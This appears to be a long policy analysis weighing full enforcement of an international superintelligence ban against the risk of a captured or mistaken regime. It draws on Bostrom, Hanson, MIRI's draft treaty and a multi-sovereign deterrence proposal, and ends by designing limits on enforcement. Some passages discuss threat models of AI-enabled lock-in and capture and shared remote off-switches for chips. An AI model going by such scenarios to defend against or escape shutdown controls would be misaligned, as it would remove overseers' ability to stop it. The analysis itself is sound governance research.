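Let *h* be the yearly chance that a hold-out causes a catastrophe if the regime tolerates hold-outs, and *h*′ the chance under full coverage, which is above zero because some projects would stay hidden. Let *k* be the yearly chance that the regime makes a serious mistake or falls to a faction. The chance that nobody ever puts this right is *q*₁ while outsiders remain and *q*₂ without them. Full coverage is then worth having when

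*h* − *h*′ > *k*(*q*₂ − *q*₁)

The left side is the yearly risk that full coverage removes, and the right side is the yearly risk of permanent failure that it adds. With *k* at 0.01, *q*₁ at 0.1 and *q*₂ at 0.5, the threshold is 0.4 per cent a year, or about 11 per cent over thirty years (1 − 0.996³⁰).

If *i* and *x* stayed constant, somebody would eventually correct every mistake and *q* would be zero. A mistake becomes permanent only if something makes correction impossible, such as a faction completing an AI police force that nobody can switch off. Suppose this happens at a rate of *l* a year while the mistake lasts. The chance that it happens before correction is *l*/(*l* + *i* + *x*). With the earlier values of *i* and *x*, *q*₁ is 0.1 if *l* is about 0.011. If *l* rises to 0.02 once the faction has no rivals to slow it down, *q*₂ is 0.02/0.04, or 0.5.

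If the regime obeyed its own ban and never had such AI, *l* and both values of *q* would be close to zero, and full coverage would only prolong mistakes, though that could still do serious harm. If a serious mistake began, on average, after a century of good policy, people would live under one a third of the time when mistakes lasted 50 years, and an eleventh of the time when they lasted 10.

The condition also needs a weight for how bad lasting tyranny is beside extinction (*w*) and a term for wars that enforcement causes (*c*):

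*h* − *h*′ > *wk*(*q*₂ − *q*₁) + *c*

Evidence can't settle the value of *w*. 80,000 Hours considers a permanent totalitarian regime to be as bad as extinction or worse, which makes *w* at least 1. *Singleton*, a forum post on the risks and benefits of world government, likewise counts a stable world tyranny as an existential risk. Someone who thinks most lives under such a government would still be worth living might choose 0.2, which lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.08 per cent.

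Suppose that strikes on hold-outs add a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war, and that such a war is a quarter as bad as extinction. Then *c* is 0.05 per cent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the danger of war as low under an internationally agreed halt and high when countries restrain each other by threatening sabotage. The low rating is plausible for a halt that nearly every state has accepted. But a coalition that sabotaged and bombed the remaining states would face some of the danger of the sabotage scenario.

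### Which input decides the answer

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others at *k* = 1 per cent a year, *q*₂ − *q*₁ = 0.4, *w* = 1 and *c* = 0.

| Input | Low value | Yearly threshold | High value | Yearly threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* | 0.1% a year | 0.04% | 5% a year | 2% |
| *q*₂ − *q*₁ | 0.05 | 0.05% | 0.8 | 0.8% |
| *w* | 0.1 | 0.04% | 2 | 0.8% |
| *c* | 0 | 0.4% | 0.2% a year | 0.6% |

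People disagree even more about *h*. Someone who gives hold-outs an even chance of destroying the world within twenty years puts *h* at about 3.4 per cent a year. If full coverage removed nearly all of that, the benefit would exceed every threshold in the table. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary puts *h* near zero, below every threshold except zero. So for anyone with strong views about the danger from hold-outs, *h* decides the answer. For people in between, *k* matters most, because it has the widest plausible range of the remaining variables.

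A single *k* also combines honest mistakes with captures. Suppose honest mistakes happen at a rate of 5 per cent a year, and full coverage raises the chance that one becomes permanent by 2 percentage points. They then add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk. If captures happen at a rate of 0.5 per cent a year, and full coverage raises the chance that one becomes permanent by 60 points, they add 0.3 points. The total is again 0.4 points, but captures account for three-quarters of it, although they are a tenth as common.

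The drug conventions and the invasion of Iraq suggest that regimes make serious mistakes more often than once a century. History is a much weaker guide to how often a faction would capture a regime like this, since no comparable regime has existed.

### How dangerous the hold-outs are

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives an influential argument for taking a high *h* seriously. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and sooner or later extortionists,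 nihilists or people who were just curious would have blown up cities.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

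The remedy depends on who could do the damage. If individuals could, states would need to watch people closely enough to intercept them. Bostrom describes a tag worn around the neck that sends video and sound to AI systems for analysis. He calculates that monitoring everyone this way would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. If the danger is that states have strong reasons to strike first, watching citizens does not help, and some authority must be able to restrain the states.

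Some dangers would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, Bostrom argues, even a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would be unacceptable, including a well-governed one whose constitution protected privacy. Under those assumptions, *h* stays high until the last hold-out gives in. But the authority he describes only needs to reliably solve coordination problems that could devastate civilisation. It need not be able to make states cooperate on anything else. Under the hypothesis, one dominant superpower could provide that authority, with or without full legitimacy.

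An AI ban could be narrow in this way as long as dangerous training needs thousands of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues warn that if algorithms keep improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor all of those computers and consider it morally undesirable to try, which is part of their case for restricting research. If the restrictions failed, superintelligence would become more like the nuclear weapon Bostrom imagines people making from glass and batteries, and enforcing the ban would require something closer to the surveillance tags he imagines everyone wearing around their necks.

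Bostrom's low bar for devastation, the loss of 15 per cent of the world's people, also affects the arithmetic. The world could recover from such a loss, but by definition not from a permanent tyranny. If the loss were a tenth as bad as a permanent tyranny, full coverage would have to prevent a yearly risk of 4 per cent, rather than 0.4 per cent, to be worthwhile.

MIRI's case needs no such adjustment, because it expects extinction. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI surpasses humans at all tasks. They also cite the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of 20 per cent. These are informed guesses about AI in general. Much of that danger comes from American and Chinese companies, which the ban would restrain even if it tolerated hold-outs elsewhere.

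Suppose hold-outs alone still carried a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction. That is about 0.35 per cent a year if spread over thirty years, slightly below the illustrative threshold, but about 1.05 per cent a year if spread over ten, well above it. People who agree that a 10 per cent risk of extinction is unacceptable could therefore still disagree about full coverage, depending on how soon they expect the danger.

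They could also disagree about how much of the danger full coverage would remove. If half the danger came from projects inspectors could not find, the benefit in the ten-year case would fall to about 0.5 per cent a year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied to Bostrom that he had not yet seen data showing that small groups could do more damage than before. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had found AK-47 rifles and nuclear weapons about equally lethal per dollar. This counts against the fear that lone individuals are growing more destructive, but it is weaker evidence about a state with a large data centre. Hanson also worried that extreme cases make bad policy, because it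 is hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more governance against unlikely disasters that call for less. Both sides of the break-even condition are mostly made up of such disasters.

Caplan raised similar doubts on Econlib in 2008, arguing that few of the problems people called intolerable turned out to be so. Some countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century gradually grew rich, while others that waged "total war" on it starved. On this view, frightened governments will tend to overestimate *h*. In the same post, Caplan wrote that AI was not clearly a greater threat to his life than air travel. That judgment predates modern AI, but his point about overreaction does not depend on it. The Cato Institute goes further, arguing that a world government probably isn't needed to solve the world's major problems and might make some of them worse. If that were also true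 of an AI regime, *h*′ could exceed *h*, and full coverage would have drawbacks but no benefit.

### How permanent a failure could be

There is no direct evidence for *q*₂, since no regime has ever had full coverage, and nobody could wait long enough to confirm that a failure was permanent. The published guesses are lower than the illustrative numbers. Caplan's 25 per cent chance of lasting tyranny under a single world government comes to about 0.03 per cent a year if spread evenly over his thousand years. 80,000 Hours puts the total chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. One per cent spread over thirty years is also about 0.03 per cent a year.

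If those figures were right, even a small danger from hold-outs would justify full coverage. But the 80,000 Hours estimate covers all the ways the world might develop, including those without full coverage. Caplan's average could also be misleading if AI concentrated most of a thousand years' risk in a few decades. 80,000 Hours says it is unsure how to weigh the benefits of strong international institutions against the danger that totalitarians capture them.

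MIRI's own paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rates the risk of harmful lock-in as middling under a halt, the same as under today's light regulation or mutual threats of sabotage. The halt does better overall mainly because the paper rates its risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low.

Bostrom accepts that a captured world government could mean "game over for political progress", since it might forbid the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. In the model, such a government has *x* at zero. He says his argument adds a reason for stronger global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true, but he gives no overall verdict on whether the world should have it.

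Hanson expects a world government to be hard to remove and bad at governing. He argued in an earlier post on Overcoming Bias that such a government could preserve itself even if it did harm, because it would face no outside threats. But he thought a first attempt would probably promise too much, make people visibly worse off and end with many of them vowing never to try again. He therefore advised supporters of world government to develop better ways of running large organisations before attempting one.

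In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, he identified a danger in that advice. One of the better methods he has in mind is futarchy, his proposal to use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve a stated goal. A world government that used it might be competent enough to last, and if its goal was bad, its competence would make things worse. Likewise, excellent inspectors and administrators in an AI regime would probably make fewer mistakes, which lowers *k*, but people would find it harder to escape the mistakes that remained, which raises *q*₂.

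Hanson has also warned that a single government could destroy everyone. In his analogy, a person whose mood changes monthly, and who would die in any suicidal month, needs a thousand safe months in a row to live to 83. A commenter on Overcoming Bias applied the human suicide rate to a world government. That rate is about 0.013 per cent a year (13.42 per 100,000), which is small compared with the other numbers here. It would give the government a 98.67 per cent chance of surviving its first century but only a 26.1 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. Another commenter objected that war between states is a more likely cause of mass death. For a regime that controlled only AI chips, Hanson's worry would matter mainly if its members built superintelligence themselves.

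### When the risks are linked

Multiplying averages can mislead if the inputs rise and fall together. Suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes very powerful while the ban is in force. If it does, *k* is 1.8 per cent and *q*₂ − *q*₁ is 0.75, because factions have more to gain and better tools for keeping what they gain. If it does not, the values are 0.2 per cent and 0.05. The averages are still 1 per cent and 0.4, which would give the same threshold of 0.4 per cent as before. But the products in the two cases average 0.68 per cent, so using the averages makes full coverage look considerably safer than it is.

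Another link between the two dangers favours full coverage. If the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government, as Forethought suggests, a hold-out that succeeded could impose a permanent tyranny. Forethought tentatively prefers a government-led project to a private one, partly because a private company's AGI might obey its chief executive, which would probably lead to autocracy. A hold-out ruled by a dictator would pose the same risk. Since the regime would prevent one possible tyranny by stopping the hold-out, while making another more likely, *h* should include the chance of tyranny as well as extinction.

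### Deciding in stages

The model so far treats full coverage as a single choice, which makes it look worse than it might be if members could change course. Suppose full coverage is equally likely to remove a yearly risk of 2 per cent or one of only 0.02 per cent, and its drawbacks amount to 0.4 per cent a year either way. If we add up the yearly figures and ignore compounding, imposing it for thirty years has an expected net benefit of about 18 percentage points. If members could learn within five years which risk they faced, waiting until then and imposing full coverage only if the risk was the larger one would be worth 20 points. If learning took ten years, waiting would be worth only 16.

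Scher and colleagues doubt that waiting would give the answer in time. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities, and that once someone trains a dangerous system, governments will have to control its use as well as further training. Meanwhile, chips would spread and governments might build secret facilities. Bostrom adds that states can take decades to negotiate even when the stakes are clear. States could need protection from a danger soon after they recognise it, or even before.

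Members could prepare for enforcement without starting it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI projects everywhere. Governments could build it before they agreed that a halt was necessary. Scher and colleagues outline a gradual path to their agreement, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. Bostrom considers similar preparations for mass surveillance and warns that they would create a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" even if nobody intended to use it. But he thinks a careful project begun in calm conditions could reduce that danger if it prevented a worse project begun in a crisis.

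In the same example, the members would do best to impose full coverage immediately and lift it after five years if the danger proved small. That would be worth about 23 points. But if they were as likely as not to refuse to lift it, its value would fall to about 21 points, barely better than waiting.

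## Limits on enforcement that could keep the future correctable

It would be better for members to agree on limits to enforcement before they have full coverage, because they might refuse to give it up afterward. A good limit would still let them stop a country that was building superintelligence. It would also help people discover and undo an honest mistake, and it would keep working after a faction had captured the regime. Few limits do all of this. Some limits are already in the MIRI draft, others come from earlier sanctions regimes, and a few exist only as proposals.

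### Attacking the data centre and sparing the government

Article XII of the MIRI draft forbids members to pursue regime change, seize territory or resources, or occupy a country permanently. Scher and colleagues also tell attackers to minimise harm to civilians and essential services, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

A government that loses a data centre but keeps its ministries, newspapers and universities can still argue that the ban is mistaken and show other countries how it manages without inspectors.

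Governments have sometimes respected limits of this kind. In February 1991 the American-led coalition stopped fighting once it had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, leaving Saddam Hussein in power. But in March 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect Libyan civilians and ruled out a foreign occupation, and NATO bombed for seven months, until rebels had killed Muammar Gaddafi. NATO's leaders argued that civilians would never be safe while he ruled. Members of an AI regime could make the same argument for removing a government that kept rebuilding its data centre.

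Members might well face such a government. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's reactor prompted Saddam to start a secret weapons programme. A rule against regime change therefore means that members must watch the country after a strike, and perhaps attack it again. They could still stop a project large and visible enough for an air strike to reach.

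A captured regime could break the rule. If the enforcers will later need other governments' votes, breaking it would make those votes harder to get. Russia and China cited the Libya campaign when they vetoed resolutions on Syria, and the UN Security Council has not authorised a similar campaign since. A faction that controlled both seats on the draft's Executive Council would not need anyone else's vote.

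### Evidence, warnings and conditions for stopping

Under the draft, members should try milder measures before attacking, but the attacker judges the evidence itself. The attacker must publicly name the activities and equipment it is targeting, set conditions for stopping, and promise to stop once they are met.

The United States did roughly this in October 1962. It showed the Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba, chose a naval blockade over an air strike, and announced the conditions for lifting the blockade. It lifted the blockade on 20 November, after the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles and agreed to remove its bombers.

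In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the Council satellite pictures and intercepted phone calls as evidence that Iraq was hiding forbidden weapons. Most of his case was wrong. Because he had made it in public, others could test it, and a month later ElBaradei rejected one of its main claims, that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, but the invasion still went ahead. Publishing evidence makes errors easier to find but does not oblige anyone to act on them.

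The draft also lets an attacker delay its statement until "security permits", so a state that carries out secret sabotage might never have to make one. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted to sabotaging Iran's centrifuges with malware, so neither has had to justify it. A fixed deadline, perhaps sixty days, would close most of this gap.

A second check before any attack would do more to prevent honest mistakes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks what governments could use as secondary verification, a costlier and more reliable check after a first alarm, such as sending inspectors or going through a data centre's logs. A hospital's training run may look the same as a superintelligence project in satellite images, but its logs would probably look different. Members would usually have time for this check. A country with 20,000 H100s would need about two months for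 a training run a hundred times the draft's upper limit.

Some supporters of deterrence do not want clear conditions. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends announcing ambiguous thresholds so that a government can respond to circumstances and need not attack merely to keep its word. This is reasonable advice for a state worried about its credibility, but a non-member that wants to avoid enforcement cannot obey a threshold nobody has specified.

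The draft's conditions for stopping also favour the attacker. An attack must end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has stopped, when someone verifies that the target has lost or surrendered its chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat is over. A country that switched off its machines and invited inspectors in, but kept its chips, would still depend on the coalition attacking it to end the attack.

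### Powers that expire

Members could agree that their authority to sanction or attack non-members expires after two years unless they vote to renew it. A mistaken policy would then end without anyone having to assemble a majority against it.

The UN sanctions on Iraq had no expiry date. The Security Council imposed them in August 1990. After the Gulf War, it made the removal of forbidden weapons the condition for ending the ban on Iraqi exports, but any permanent member could veto a decision to lift the ban. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on those weapons. Iraq had already destroyed nearly all of the weapons, and the main sanctions lasted until after the invasion of 2003.

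The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran deliberately used the same difficulty, through a rule known as snapback. Resolution 2231 suspended the UN's sanctions on Iran, but if a participant in the deal reported a significant breach, the Council had to vote within 30 days on whether to continue the relief (UN News, 2025). If it adopted nothing, the old sanctions returned automatically, so a veto, which usually blocks sanctions, could only help restore them.

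Britain, France and Germany triggered the rule in August 2025. On 19 September, four Council members voted to continue sanctions relief for Iran, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which also failed, and the sanctions came back on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad and halt arms deals, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*. They also again prohibit Iran from enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

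The snapback rule was itself due to expire on 18 October, which probably explains some of the three governments' haste. Governments are tempted to use powers they are about to lose, so an AI coalition might launch a strike shortly before its authority to do so expired.

After the sanctions automatically returned, states disagreed over whether they were valid. Russia and China argue that the whole resolution ended on schedule in October 2025. The Europeans argue that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions ended, according to Security Council Report (2026), a research group that follows the Council. By March 2026 the two sides needed a vote just to hold a meeting on Iran, which the Council approved by 11 to 2, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

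The committee meant to oversee UN sanctions on Iran has neither a chair nor a panel of experts (The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026)). On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the panel's mandate, which eleven Security Council members supported. Britain's ambassador replied that the sanctions still bound every UN member (The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026)). Similarly, a Russian veto in March 2024 ended fourteen years of expert monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea but left the sanctions in place.

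In both cases the authority to monitor lapsed while the penalties, at least in the Western view, remained in force. A regime designed to correct its mistakes would instead let its authority to punish expire. Its authority to inspect and publish would continue by default, because monitoring can produce evidence for lifting a penalty as well as for keeping it.

Expiry would sometimes end a justified power too. Suppose members vote every two years, and a justified power has a 2 per cent chance of failing each time. It would have about a 26 per cent chance of lapsing within thirty years (1 − 0.98¹⁵). A mistaken power with a 10 per cent chance of failing at each vote would have about a 79 per cent chance of lapsing over the same period. Whether expiry is worth the risk of losing a justified power depends on what would remain in place after a lapse. If controls on chips continued and only the authority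 to use force ended, members could probably survive a gap of some months.

Renewal can also become routine. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every American president since has extended it each year. When renewal must be unanimous, a single government can delay it. In March 2025 Hungary held up the renewal of European Union sanctions on people linked to Russia's war until the other governments removed several names from the list.

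If a faction captures the enforcement authority, an expiry date helps only if the faction lacks the votes to renew it. Two colluding founders could renew their own authority indefinitely. Requiring a vote of all the members would make renewal harder for them, but a founder that lost the vote would still have its missiles.

### A hearing that the enforcers do not control

Under the MIRI draft, a member can complain that another has misused Protective Actions. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues hope that these short deadlines will persuade members to wait for a ruling before they attack. If the Executive Council finds an attack unnecessary or disproportionate, it can call for sanctions on the attacker or make it give up AI hardware. But the Council acts by consensus, so either founder can block a penalty against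 itself, and non-members cannot file complaints at all.

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was in a similar position. In October 2001 a Security Council committee listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda, which obliged every state to freeze his assets. The committee did not show him its evidence, and he could not appeal its decision to a court. So he sued the European Union, which had written the freeze into its own law. In 2008 the European Court of Justice held that it could review the EU law, even though that law carried out a Security Council decision, and that the law had violated Kadi's right to defend himself. The EU listed him again after sending him a short summary of reasons, and lost again in 2013.

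Judgments like this made governments worry that their courts would stop enforcing the list. In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson, who hears petitions from people on the list and questions the governments involved. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless all fifteen members of the committee reject it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. The default therefore favours the outside reviewer. Most people whose cases the office has completed have come off the list, including Kadi in October 2012.

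The Ombudsperson covers only the sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. People listed under the Iran or North Korea sanctions cannot use the office, and it does not handle disputes between states. But an AI regime could borrow the default rule. A panel of judges and scientists whom the Executive Council did not appoint would hear the non-member's case. If the panel found the evidence inadequate, members could not attack unless nearly all of them voted to overrule it.

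Kadi waited eleven years with his bank account frozen, but a decision about a training run could not take that long. A panel hearing AI cases would have to rule within days, and the accused government would have to stop the run and admit inspectors in the meantime. A government that refused would lose its right to a hearing before being attacked. Under these conditions, a hearing would give a dangerous hold-out little extra time.

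Enforcers who cannot control a review body can disable it by leaving its seats empty. Members of the World Trade Organization could overturn its appeal court's rulings only by consensus, but the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear a case. The court that helped Kadi was safer because it belonged to a different organisation, and European banks obeyed it. A faction would find it harder to obstruct dozens of existing national and regional courts than a single new panel. Those courts could release money or free a prisoner, but they could not stop a missile strike.

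### An off-switch that several states control

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes dividing enforcement power among rival states, a plan it calls the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy. The plan builds on the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues described. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended that idea against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

Unlike the MIRI draft, this plan has an international organisation build advanced AI. The organisation would gather most of the world's frontier chips at one or a few monitored sites. It would start with a strong executive modelled on that of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries ran those industries together after the Second World War. The plan gives member states several ways to stop this organisation:

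- They would appoint its leaders for fixed terms, and a parliament could dismiss them.
- A large enough minority of states could impose a pause on AI development against the organisation's wishes.
- Around 30 per cent of them could switch off computing clusters remotely, though the proposal would consider a higher figure, even above half.
- In extreme cases, a state with the necessary missiles could destroy a site on its own. The sites would be far from cities to limit the deaths.

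A low threshold for using the switch makes it hard for a member government to protect its own dangerous project. If any three of ten members could use the switch, that government would need seven others to refrain. Suppose each member independently has a 50 per cent chance of recognising a real danger and a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one. With a threshold of three, members would halt a dangerous project about 95 per cent of the time and a harmless one about 7 per cent of the time. With a threshold of six, they would almost never halt a harmless project, but would halt a dangerous one only about 38 per cent of the time.

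The MIRI draft in effect sets the threshold for force at one state, since any member may attack on its own judgment. If all ten members were able and willing to attack alone, a harmless project would have about a 65 per cent chance of being attacked. Real governments share intelligence and prejudices, so their errors would not be independent, but requiring a few states to agree would still prevent many mistaken attacks.

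Remote switches work only on chips that have them. If a non-member used older or home-made chips, members would again have to rely on sabotage and air strikes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that these depend on spotting the danger in time.

The switch does nothing to correct a ban that is too strict. Thirty per cent of members could keep a harmless project switched off, even if the other 70 per cent accepted it.

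It protects against capture better than any written rule, because a faction would have to win over more than 70 per cent of the members or tamper with the hardware. But this organisation would be building advanced AI, and whoever took over the organisation might use that AI to defend the sites. By the proposal's estimate, even the United States would need more than three to five years after AGI to gain a decisive military advantage. If technology advanced as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the other states might have less time than that suggests.

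The Coal and Steel Community offers some encouragement. In 1959 its executive asked for emergency powers to deal with a glut of coal, and the member governments refused. But nobody was trying to seize power, and the governments didn't need to threaten the executive with missiles. The proposal's author is unsure whether the whole approach would do more good than harm. A regime that kept the ban could avoid the worst of the danger by adopting the shared switch without building the AI.

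### Asylum and free speech for critics

Article X of the MIRI draft promises whistleblowers asylum and safe passage, and voids contracts that forbid them to speak. It covers contractors, suppliers, officials and their families. These protections make enforcement easier because insiders can expose hidden violations. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly employed about 40,000 people to make them. According to *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, Western governments learned the true scale only from defectors.

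Scher and colleagues cite two American laws as precedents. One, from 1949, let the government admit up to a hundred defectors a year, with their families, if they were useful to national security or intelligence. The other, from 1992, offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists and other specialists. Both laws served American interests. People who merely argue that the ban has lasted too long are of no use to any member government, and the draft does not protect them.

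A broader clause could forbid members from punishing or extraditing anyone for arguing that the rules are wrong, and let non-members shelter such people without penalty. Belgium passed a comparable law in 1833 that barred extradition for political offences, and other countries copied it.

A footnote in the draft suggests that members might explore making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity, which would undermine this protection. The 1951 Refugee Convention denies refugee status to anyone if there are serious reasons to believe they committed such a crime. A government that wanted an inconvenient scientist back would then only have to make the accusation plausible.

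Political argument can be hard to separate from forbidden research. In 1979 the American government obtained a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, wanted to show that secrecy was preventing a proper debate about nuclear weapons. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar details.

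A researcher who thought the regime's limits were in the wrong place might likewise need to describe a method for getting around them. She could submit the method confidentially to the review panel and publish everything else. Readers would then have to accept part of her case on trust.

With that exception, free speech and asylum would barely reduce safety and would help to correct every kind of honest mistake. After a capture, both would depend on at least one state being able to refuse the captors' demand to return a critic.

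### Chips and defences for non-members

The MIRI draft makes such refusals harder over time by denying non-members AI chips "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". A more correctable regime would supply chips to any state that accepted inspections, even if it rejected the rest of the treaty. The Montreal Protocol similarly let non-members trade if they kept to its limits.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has run a comparable scheme for nuclear fuel since 2019, keeping a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. If politics interrupts a country's normal supply, the country can buy from the reserve, provided it accepts full inspections. The agency's director general applies criteria that the board approved in advance, so hostile governments cannot block individual sales.

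A non-member would need enough supervised AI computing for its hospitals and banks, and for software that finds and fixes weaknesses in its networks before anyone exploits them. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would go further for its members by dividing computing power according to population and need, so that the countries now ahead would not keep their advantage.

This limit adds the most to the danger from hold-outs. A government that expelled the inspectors and seized 10,000 H100 chips could complete a training run a hundred times over the draft's limit in about four months. Fifty countries with 1,000 chips each could do it in just over three weeks if they linked their machines efficiently. If algorithms kept improving, the safe allowance would also keep shrinking. Software that finds weaknesses in order to repair them can also help an attacker.

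A remote switch would reduce the danger from seized chips, but whoever held it could threaten to shut down hospitals. If several states that were not allies had to use it together, non-members would be safer from blackmail and the regime could still stop a seizure. A country with reliable computing and secure networks could then refuse to hand over a fugitive, even to a captured regime, though it could not hold out for long against a faction with superintelligence.

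### Who decides when the ban ends

Scher and colleagues discuss conditions for lifting the ban, but the articles of their draft contain none. They cite a statement from late 2025, with tens of thousands of signatures, that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely and "strong public buy-in". The statement does not specify who would judge whether those conditions had been met.

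When the US Congress imposed sanctions on South Africa in 1986, it wrote the conditions for ending them into the law, including the release of Nelson Mandela and other political prisoners and the repeal of some of the main apartheid laws. In July 1991 President George H. W. Bush declared the conditions met and lifted the sanctions. The African National Congress objected that many political prisoners were still in jail. Because the conditions were public, the South African government knew what it had to do and its critics could check whether it had done it, but Bush decided whether the conditions had been met.

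An AI regime would need different voting rules for different decisions. Ending the ban, or choosing who may build superintelligence, could require the consent of both founders and two-thirds of the other members. The founders then could not lawfully authorise their own project in private. This rule would also make a ban more likely to last too long, so small changes, such as letting hospitals train somewhat larger models, should be easier to approve, perhaps by a two-thirds majority that includes at least one founder.

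Published conditions would do little to stop a determined hold-out, though they might persuade a government to join if it had feared the ban was permanent. They also give other members no physical control over the founders. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, where every member of the WHO has a vote, recommended destroying the last known stocks of smallpox virus by June 1999. One American and one Russian laboratory held the stocks, and both governments wanted to keep them. The Assembly has put off the destruction ever since.

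### Written rules and real power

| Limit | Dangerous hold-out | Honest mistake | Captured regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regime change or annexation | Members can stop large, visible sites but may have to strike again | A critical government survives | Little protection |
| Evidence, graded steps and stated conditions | Works if members detect the project early | Prevents many false alarms | Exposes some lies |
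| Authority that expires | Risk of a gap at each renewal | Ends measures that survive by habit | Depends on who votes |
| Independent hearing | Works if the training run stops meanwhile | Protects wrongly accused states | Existing courts may resist, but a new panel is easy to obstruct |
| Shared off-switch | Strong, but only for chips that have it | Cannot end an excessive ban | Strong until the captors can protect their chips |
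| Asylum and free speech | Helps to expose secret projects | Helps with every kind | Needs a state able to refuse demands |
| Supervised chips and defences | Makes it easier to break the ban | Lets people compare different policies | Helps unless the captors have superintelligence |
| Published conditions and a wider vote | Little effect | Helps to end a ban that has outlived its purpose | Withholds legal approval only |

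Limits that leave other states with real power seem to survive the capture of a regime, but they also seem to reduce safety the most. Written limits generally work only if nobody has captured the regime, though they can restrain a captured one as long as it depends on people who are free to obey someone else. The European judgments had practical force because the Security Council needed European banks to freeze Kadi's money, and the banks obeyed European courts. Written limits would lose that effect if AI systems replaced the people a regime depends on.

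The second half is only partly right, because the loss of safety depends on which powers other states keep. Sheltering whistleblowers makes the world safer, and so does the power to halt a project, apart from false alarms. Keeping the power to compute does add risk. Suppose supervised chips add 0.1 percentage points a year to the risk from hold-outs, and reduce the chance that a capture becomes permanent from 50 to 30 per cent. If captures happen at a rate of 0.5 per cent a year, the chips also remove 0.1 points of risk a year, so they would exactly meet the earlier break-even condition. Someone who thought the chips added more than this to the risk from hold-outs would not let other states keep them.

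### Putting the limits together

Enforcement against the country with cheap gas would go differently under a regime that adopted all these limits. Suppose the country has 20,000 H100s, and foreign intelligence agencies notice its training run on the third day. A team that includes inspectors from states outside the founders' alliances asks to see the logs. By the tenth day the members have published their evidence and told the government what it must do to avoid an attack.

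If the government stops the run and admits the inspectors, it gets a hearing within two weeks. If it convinces the panel that the model is for its hospitals, it could keep a small cluster under inspection, with a switch that any three of ten states could use together. If it carries on with the run, sanctions begin at once, and the members may disable the data centre by about the fortieth day, well before the country could finish a run a hundred times over the limit. The members must leave the country's government in place, and the sanctions expire after two years unless a wide vote renews them. Anyone in a member state who thinks the attack was a mistake can go abroad and campaign against it.

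Some of these limits conflict with each other. The next hold-out can learn from published evidence how the members found this one. If some member states already sympathize with the hold-out, it has a reason to wait for the renewal vote rather than comply. The founders might also refuse to join a regime in which others could switch off their chips.

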